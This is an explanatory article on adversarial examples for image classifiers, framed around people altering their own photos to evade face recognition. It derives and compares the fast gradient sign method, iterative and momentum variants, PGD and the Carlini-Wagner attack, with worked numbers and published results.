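# Adversarial examples behind face anonymization: the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack

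## What is an adversarial example, and why would someone who wants privacy make one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a neural network misclassifies it, though a person would still judge it as before. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Most research on adversarial examples comes from computer security, where the person who alters the image is the attacker, such as a fraudster trying to get a doctored picture past an automatic check. In face anonymization, the person in the photograph alters it as a defence against whoever runs the face recognition software.

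Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reported in October that the face search engine PimEyes was still operating, although the European Union had banned certain kinds of biometric face database for more than a year. Someone who can't count on enforcement can still alter a photo before posting it. An early system for doing so, *Face-Off* (2020), computes changes that stop commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ from recognising a face. It does not target face detection, the separate step of finding whether a photo contains a face. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey the use of adversarial attacks for protection. They call the owner of the picture the "protector" and the operator of the recogniser the "adversary".

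Judging by one conference, few researchers in adversarial machine learning started from the point of view of the person photographed. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read the 88 social-impact statements that came with papers on the subject at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. They judged that 62 treated resistance to attack as good regardless of the system's purpose, and that 38 cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, while only 8 rejected that framing. The statements are weak evidence of what researchers value, since 58 of them mostly restated the paper's conclusions. Still, the field's vocabulary also tends to favor the defender. For someone who wants privacy, a "successful attack" may mean that a photo stays anonymous, and a "robust" network may be one that identifies the person anyway.

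### Pixels, scores and gradients

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 of them, and a colour image needs three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Three public collections of labelled pictures recur in the experiments:

- MNIST, 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits;
- CIFAR-10, 32-by-32 colour images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks;
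- ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A classifier takes the list of numbers, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. Most of the network turns x into raw scores called logits, one per label. The last operation, softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns "cat".

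A loss function measures how wrong that output is. The usual one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Here it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss changes as one quantity increases. In training, those quantities are the weights, and the training program moves each weight slightly against its slope to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through every layer, computes both sets of slopes. For a single score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slope of z with respect to the weight w₁ is x₁, and its slope with respect to the pixel x₁ is w₁. So anyone with the weights can work out, for every pixel at once,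 whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the formal definition as three conditions. Write C(x) for the classifier's label, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image (the perturbation) and D for some measure of distance. Then x + δ is an adversarial example of x if

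C(x) = y,  C(x + δ) ≠ y,  and D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

The budget ε is the largest change allowed. Every value in x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, do not require the third condition. They count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, however large the change. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case.

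### How large is a change?

Almost all work on adversarial examples measures the perturbation δ with one of three distances, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) define in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For example, in an image of four pixels, δ = (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0) brightens the first pixel and darkens the third.

| Distance | What it measures | Value for this δ |
|---|---|---|
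| L0 | how many pixels change | 2 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the change | √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.2 |

The choice of distance determines which changes are allowed. An L∞ budget of 0.2 would also allow a change of 0.2 to all four pixels, which raises L0 to 4 and L2 to 0.4. An L0 budget of 2 would let someone turn two pixels from black to white.

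None of the three measures matches what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a large change by any of these measures. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-sized images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more, but the animals look much the same.

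The mismatch also runs the other way, since a small distance from the original image leaves room for visible damage. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and showed separate groups either original or altered images, asking which of ten labels fitted best. For one group, they altered about 4% of the pixels in each MNIST digit, or some thirty pixels, choosing the changes to mislead people as well as the network. Participants in that group named the right digit 3% of the time. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the changes in earlier papers' adversarial examples were visible.

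For a portrait, ε is at best a rough guide to whether the result is fit to post. The change can also be more visible than much of the security literature allows. Friends must still recognise the person, but they have no original to compare with the altered copy. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change "content-preserving", as opposed to indistinguishable. *Face-Off* found that people who care more about privacy tolerate larger changes.

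### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong answer chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and someone who can carry them out can also make an untargeted attack by trying every wrong label and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. In face recognition, the untargeted attack is called dodging (the software fails to match people to themselves) and the targeted one is called impersonation (it matches them to a particular other person). *ErasableMask* (2024), like many earlier protection schemes, aims at impersonation, although dodging would seem to be enough for anonymity.

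*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) puts the dodging problem into a formula:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is an embedding, the list of numbers a recogniser computes from a face, D is the distance between two such lists, and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in one of the Lp distances. As with the classifier, there is a limit on the perturbation's size, and gradients show how to change the image. But there is no correct label here, and the aim is to move the embedding as far as possible from that of one's own unaltered face. The formula states a goal and is not evidence that anyone can reach it. The paper introduces it as part of an argument that such perturbations cannot protect faces reliably.

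How well an attacker can solve the problem depends on what they know. A white-box attacker can compute exact gradients because they have the network's weights, which a black-box attacker lacks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as knowing the type of classifier but not its training data. They add that even a black-box attacker knows at least that the inputs are pixels and what task the system performs.

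Security testers favour the white-box case because it is the worst one for the defender. For privacy, however, Zhang and colleagues treat the black-box case as the more demanding one, since people can rarely inspect the service that will process their photos. They have to compute δ on a surrogate, a network they have access to, and rely on the same change working on the service.

Having to move first is a further handicap for the person seeking privacy, and probably a worse one. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must go first, because the defender can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. In anonymization, the defender is the recogniser's operator. A photo is fixed once it is online, but the operator can later compress it, filter it or retrain the network on others like it. Zhang and colleagues write that claims of protection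 most often fail against an opponent who knows about the protection and responds to it.

### Two discoveries

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen word changes could defeat them without making the message unreadable. They object to histories that begin in 2014 with deep networks. The dates support their objection, though they have a stake in the question because they did some of the earlier work.

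*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; present online version 2017) describes an attack on a detector that computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts with a malicious file x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest score within a distance d_max of it. To find it, the attacker uses gradient descent, taking a small step in the direction in which g falls fastest, returning to the edge of the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeating until the score stops falling.

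Biggio and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, where they altered a "3" until a simple linear classifier labelled it "7". The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. They then attacked detectors that judged PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The success rate fell only slightly when the attacker had to train a substitute detector on 100 samples.

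Neural networks seemed much harder to attack because their score was nearly flat over large regions, which left gradient descent without a slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards typical legitimate files, the attack worked on neural networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived from another direction and coined the name "adversarial examples". They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and so looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another. By Biggio and Roli's account they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, and were surprised to find almost nothing visible. In the notation used above, with l for the chosen wrong label, their problem was

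minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ in [0, 1].

This is hard to solve directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss that is small when the network favours l:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every value of x + δ in [0, 1].

The constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets relative to reaching the label. A larger c keeps the change smaller but raises the risk of missing the label. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for a series of values of c, looking for the one that gave the successful image closest to the original. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and the attack is named after it.

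Biggio and colleagues limited how much the input could change and looked for the most confident mistake within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would cause a given mistake. Biggio and Roli consider the first approach better for testing security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary. The same reasoning probably applies to someone who has one chance to post a photo and wants some margin.

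Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. They altered a varied set of pictures so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size in fooling the network. One small MNIST network classified all its training images correctly. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero, whereas random noise of 0.1 caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%.

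A linear classifier with no hidden layers also failed, at an average distortion of 0.062, so depth was not the cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses this result to counter the common view that the problem is a flaw of deep networks. Many of the altered images also misled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately.

They also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, which brought one network's error on ordinary test digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard penalty on large weights. But every example required its own run of L-BFGS, so the method took too much computation for routine use in training.

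## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and what do repeated steps add?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the L-BFGS search with a single formula. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. One run of backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. FGSM then moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

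### Deriving the formula

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image x, so that gᵢ is the slope for pixel i. A first-order expansion treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels, which is a good approximation for very small changes:

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker can't alter the first term, so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, which means that the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one, and in both cases it adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore

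δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient.

The best perturbation depends on how distance is measured. Under an L2 limit, all the pixels share one total, so the best perturbation, ε · g/‖g‖₂, changes pixels most where the slopes are steepest. Under L∞, each pixel has its own limit, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change elsewhere. FGSM therefore changes a blank wall behind someone's head by as much as it changes the eyes, except at pixels where the slope is exactly zero.

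The untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label y. The targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label l, so its sign is reversed:

untargeted: x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)))

targeted: x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, l)))

∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and clip replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. With ε = 0.2, a pixel at 0.95 can rise only to 1, so clipping weakens the attack somewhat in very bright or very dark areas. Neither formula guarantees a wrong label.

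### A worked example

A logistic classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts z to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0.5, and the correct answer is "yes".

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Weight × original value | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
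| Slope of the loss | −0.54 | 0.27 | −0.81 | 0.54 | |
| Change, with ε = 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | |
| New value | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Weight × new value | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 1.6, and the probability of "yes" drops from 0.73 to 0.35. Instead brightening all four pixels by 0.2 would have raised the score by 0.4.

No other change within the budget raises this classifier's loss more. Its score is linear in the pixels, so increasing a given pixel always moves the score in the same direction, whatever the image, and the loss always rises as the score falls. Because the loss curves, the expansion predicts a rise of only 0.43 when the true rise is 0.72, but FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, which are correct.

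Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a logistic classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. The perturbation followed the signs of the weights, and a person would not recognise it as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state that the gradient must be constant throughout the region the budget allows for the method to remain optimal. Real networks don't meet this condition exactly, but the inventors of FGSM expected them to come close enough because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train.

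The first results in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supported its argument. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, though the images had been rescaled, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the range from black to white. The paper also shows an ImageNet picture that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, labelled differently after a change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

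The MNIST budget is much less impressive than the ImageNet one. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, and on a portrait it would look like heavy noise. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended it by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. A budget above 0.5 is meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

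### What one step misses

On ImageNet, a larger budget did hardly any more harm, although it would always do more if the loss were a straight line. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A single FGSM step can overshoot and lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 10δ². The slope at the start is 1, so FGSM correctly increases the pixel's value, and with ε = 0.2 it adds 0.2. That is four times too far, because the loss peaks at δ = 0.05 and then falls. At δ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 lower than before the attack.

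*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared a one-step attack with a multi-step attack on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 test images. The one-step attack aimed at the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. On average, it achieved about 19% of the loss that the multi-step attack reached. The two perturbations also pointed in quite different directions, so the single step was not simply a weaker version of the same change. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13.

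### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. Others call it I-FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, its rule is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇loss(xₜ, y))),

where α is the length of a step. The clipping now has two jobs. It keeps each pixel between black and white, and it also keeps each pixel within ε of its original value, however many steps the attack takes. On the 0-to-255 scale with ε = 16, a pixel that started at 250 has to stay between 234 and 255.

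In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.02 take δ to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.06. The slope is negative at 0.06, so the next step returns δ to 0.04, and the attack then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06. The loss is 0.024 higher than at the start, close to the maximum possible rise of 0.025.

Kurakin and his co-authors changed each pixel by one brightness level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget of ε = 8. Each step needs its own run of backpropagation, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM. They also made a targeted version that steps towards the least likely label, which for a dog might be "airplane". ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

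*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 under three of these attacks. Without an attack, its accuracy was about 78%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

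Repeating the step helped a lot when the attack was targeted, but only a little when it wasn't. The middle row is hard to reconcile with later work. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 of their test images with ten untargeted steps at ε = 16. They used only images that the network had originally classified correctly, which should, if anything, have made the attack harder. Untargeted iteration is probably much stronger than the middle row suggests, though the cause of the discrepancy isn't clear.

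Repeated steps also damage the picture less, which matters more for a portrait than for most security tests. FGSM adds noise of size ε to every pixel, and Kurakin and colleagues found that when ε was large, this made images unrecognisable to people too. The iterative attacks made finer changes that left the content visible.

### Starting from a random point

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for what Biggio and colleagues did in 2013: gradient steps, each with a return to the permitted region. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack on neural networks. Their version begins at a random point within the budget,

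x₀ = x + random noise, with every value of the noise between −ε and ε,

and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇loss(xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π stands for projection onto the nearest allowed image. With an L∞ budget, projection is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as before. With an L2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. So for L∞, the additions are the random start and the option of running the attack from several starts and keeping the result with the highest loss.

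A random start helps because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss curves sharply very close to the images, especially in networks trained on one-step attacks. A small random move before calculating the gradient was enough to escape this curvature, and it made a single-step attack clearly stronger than FGSM for the same size of perturbation. In face anonymization there is a simpler reason. When the goal is to move an embedding away from that of the original photo, the distance starts at zero, its minimum, where the gradient gives no uphill direction, so the image must first be changed slightly.

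Ten or twenty steps could still end at a low local maximum of the loss when a much higher one exists within the perturbation budget. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, with perturbations roughly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

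Their own tests show that adding steps and random starts still makes the attack stronger. They trained an MNIST network to resist perturbations of ε = 0.3. It kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD, and 90.4% with 20 random starts for each image. With 100 steps and 20 starts, it kept 89.3%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing that network with FGSM alone would have overstated its resistance by about ten percentage points. FGSM came close to PGD only for small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear.

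### Adding momentum

Adversarial examples made on a surrogate network with the iterative method often transfer to other networks less well than those made with a single step. Dong and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting. Repeated steps follow the surrogate's loss into small peaks that other networks don't share. A single step, however, fits the surrogate too loosely to fool it reliably.

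Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves according to the sign of the total. With m₀ = 0 and x₀ = x, each of T steps is

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇loss(xₜ, y) / ‖∇loss(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T.

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale, since their size varies a lot during an attack. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method is the same as the plain iterative method, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. If a pixel's scaled slope is 0.003 on the first step and −0.001 on the second, the plain method moves the pixel up and then back down. With μ = 1, the total after two steps is still positive (0.002), so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up again.

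Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best with μ at about 1. They generated perturbations on Inception v3 with ε = 16 and ten steps, and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. The figures are the share of images each network misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
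| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

They won both attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference with this method, using several surrogates at once. It is less certain why momentum helps. The direction of the perturbation changed less from step to step, which fits their explanation that momentum helps the attack escape small peaks. But they also point out that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 length within the same L∞ limit, and that this may account for some of the improvement.

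Momentum's gain over a single step was smaller in a much larger comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made perturbations using a ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other networks, five of which had defences. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of images, while I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each fooled it on more than 99%. Across the other twelve networks, their reported success rates average about 29% for FGSM, 22% for I-FGSM and 33% for MI-FGSM, the same order as in 2017.

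### Which of these do researchers still use?

Researchers use FGSM and its iterative variants for different purposes. FGSM is mostly a baseline that needs little compute. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, tests it alongside PGD, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and three other attacks at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Researchers also use FGSM to make training examples quickly. MI-FGSM is the usual starting point for attacks that have to transfer to other models, and Wang and colleagues use it as the default base for most of the other techniques in their benchmark.

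The standard attack for testing a network whose weights are available is PGD or a method derived from it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses a typical set-up of 20 steps of length 0.25ε, a random start and three restarts. Twenty such steps could cover a distance of 5ε, more than enough to cross the allowed region from one side to the other. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses ordinary PGD to check networks during training and stronger tools for the final test.

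In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced one of those tools, Auto-PGD, to remove the need to choose a step length. A fixed step can make the attack keep jumping over the peak, as in the one-pixel example. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. It also uses momentum. On 43 networks trained to resist attack, it beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32. The average gain was modest, with accuracy under attack at 54.0%, against 54.8% for the best single setting of PGD.

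Croce and Hein found a second weakness, in the loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the slopes of the cross-entropy loss become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the sign of zero gives no direction. This happened for almost every pixel with one published CIFAR-10 network, so the network looked much more resistant to PGD than it was. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change its labels, made the attack work. AutoAttack, their suite of four attacks, therefore runs Auto-PGD a second time with a loss based on the differences between logits.

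## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find a smaller change?

PGD and related attacks keep the change within a fixed budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack, like L-BFGS, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, devised it to test defensive distillation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes defensive distillation as the state-of-the-art defence of its day. As with L-BFGS, gradient descent can't enforce the condition C(x + δ) = l directly, because the predicted label has no useful gradient.

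There are versions for the L2, L0 and L∞ distances. The L2 version comes first here because the L0 version runs it repeatedly.

### Replacing the condition with a penalty

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network returns the label l. They then add f to the distance, with a weight c:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ in [0, 1].

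The L-BFGS attack minimised a similar sum but put c on the distance. Here a larger c pushes harder towards the wrong label.

The four-pixel classifier from the FGSM example shows the effect of c. Its score was 1.0, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the score reaches 0. Suppose f equals the score when the score is positive, and 0 otherwise. With c = 0.05, the sum is smallest when the score is still 0.55, because lowering the score further would increase the squared distance by more than it reduced c · f. With c = 0.1, the score falls to 0.1. It reaches 0 at c = 0.111, with a perturbation of L2 length 0.24, the shortest that changes the answer. Any larger c gives the same perturbation.

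If c is too large in a deep network, the first steps of gradient descent reduce f as fast as possible while barely limiting the distance, and the search ends at a worse solution. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best they could get from any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The attack therefore finds c by a form of binary search, raising it after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one.

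### The function f

The attack computes f from the logits. Writing Zᵢ for the logit of label i,

f(x′) = max( (largest Zᵢ with i ≠ l) − Zₗ, −κ ).

The function f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with a floor at −κ. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1), and the target is the second class. The first class's logit is 2 higher than the target's, so f = 2. After some steps, the logits are (3.9, 4.1, 1). The network now returns the second class, and the difference is −0.2.

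With κ = 0, the floor makes f equal to 0 at this point. More confidence in the wrong label no longer lowers the sum, so the search reduces only the distance, moving the image back towards the original until the label is about to change again. With κ = 5, f is −0.2 and can still fall to −5, so the search continues until the second class leads by 5, which takes a larger change. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and larger values when an image had to fool a different network.

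Software libraries define f in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents one such library, adds κ to the difference and sets the minimum of f to 0. With κ = 5, the two sets of logits above give 7 and 4.8. This doesn't change the slopes, and the attack has succeeded when f reaches 0.

### Why logits?

Any function that turns negative when the label changes could serve as f. Carlini and Wagner tested seven, each on 1,000 random cases. These are their MNIST results for randomly chosen target labels:

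| What f measures | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target label | 4.35 | 100% |
| Lead of the strongest other label, in probability | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same lead, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Another logarithmic function of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Lead of the strongest other label, in logits | 3.47 | 100% |
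| The same lead, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages include only successful attacks, so the 3.22 in the second row probably comes from the easier cases. All these distances are about twice those in the paper's final MNIST comparison, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation for the failures is that no single c suits the whole search when f depends on a probability. Suppose the target's logit is 14 below the leading one and the other labels are negligible. The target's probability is then about 0.0000008, and it rises at a rate of only 0.0000008 per unit of logit. When the two logits are equal, the rate is 0.25, about 300,000 times as high. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. The gap between logits, however, closes at the same rate throughout.

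Measurements on real networks fit this account. The target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9) along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. The final c from the search averaged about a million for the objective based on a probability of 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for cross-entropy's poor results, but it is less convincing here. When the target's probability is tiny, the cross-entropy for that label falls by about 1 for each unit increase in the target's logit, so it is not flat near the original image. The flat cross-entropy that stalled PGD was the loss for the correct label. Cross-entropy also never failed in their trial, though it found changes about 25% larger than the logit objective did. The cause of that gap isn't clear.

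### Keeping the picture valid

Clipping the image after each step, as PGD does, can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Another option is to clip only inside f, but then a pixel can drift to 1.3, say, where small changes have no effect on f and the slope is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead introduce a new variable v for each pixel and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(vᵢ) + 1).

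The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever v is. For example, v = 0 gives a brightness of 0.5, v = 1 gives 0.88 and v = 3 gives 0.998. The optimiser can therefore change v freely without clipping the pixel.

The tanh step seems to have mattered little, though it is the most distinctive part of the construction. With the logit objective, the average distance was 3.47 using tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step. Only clipping inside f was clearly worse, at 4.11.

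Carlini and Wagner chose Adam for the search, a common optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took longer. Any of these methods can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the attack also starts from several random points near the original image, no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

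Saving the result as an image rounds each value, usually to one of 256 brightness levels per colour. Rounding hardly affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but it can undo a much smaller change. On ImageNet, the attack's changes had an average L2 distance of 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in each image, a change of that size is less than half a level per number, and rounding would erase it. When rounding spoils an example, the attack changes one pixel value at a time until the network returns the target label again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed, and their success rates are for the rounded images.

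### Changing fewer pixels

The L0 distance is a count, so it has no useful slope. The L0 attack begins by letting every pixel change and then shrinks the set:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. For each of these, multiply its change by the slope of f there, to estimate how much it helped to lower f.
3. Restore the pixel that helped least to its original value and keep it fixed from then on.
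4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

A pixel that changed by 0.3 where the slope has size 0.1 contributed about 0.03, while one that changed by 0.1 where the slope has size 0.8 contributed 0.08, so the attack would fix the first pixel before the second. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels. To save time, each run starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one.

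The process ends with a set from which the attack can't remove another pixel, though a quite different and smaller set may exist.

### Limiting the largest change

The L∞ distance causes a different problem because it depends only on the pixel that changes most. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the distance penalises only the first. Gradient descent reduces the first change while the second grows, and then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner found that this back-and-forth produced very poor results.

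They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum over all pixels of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

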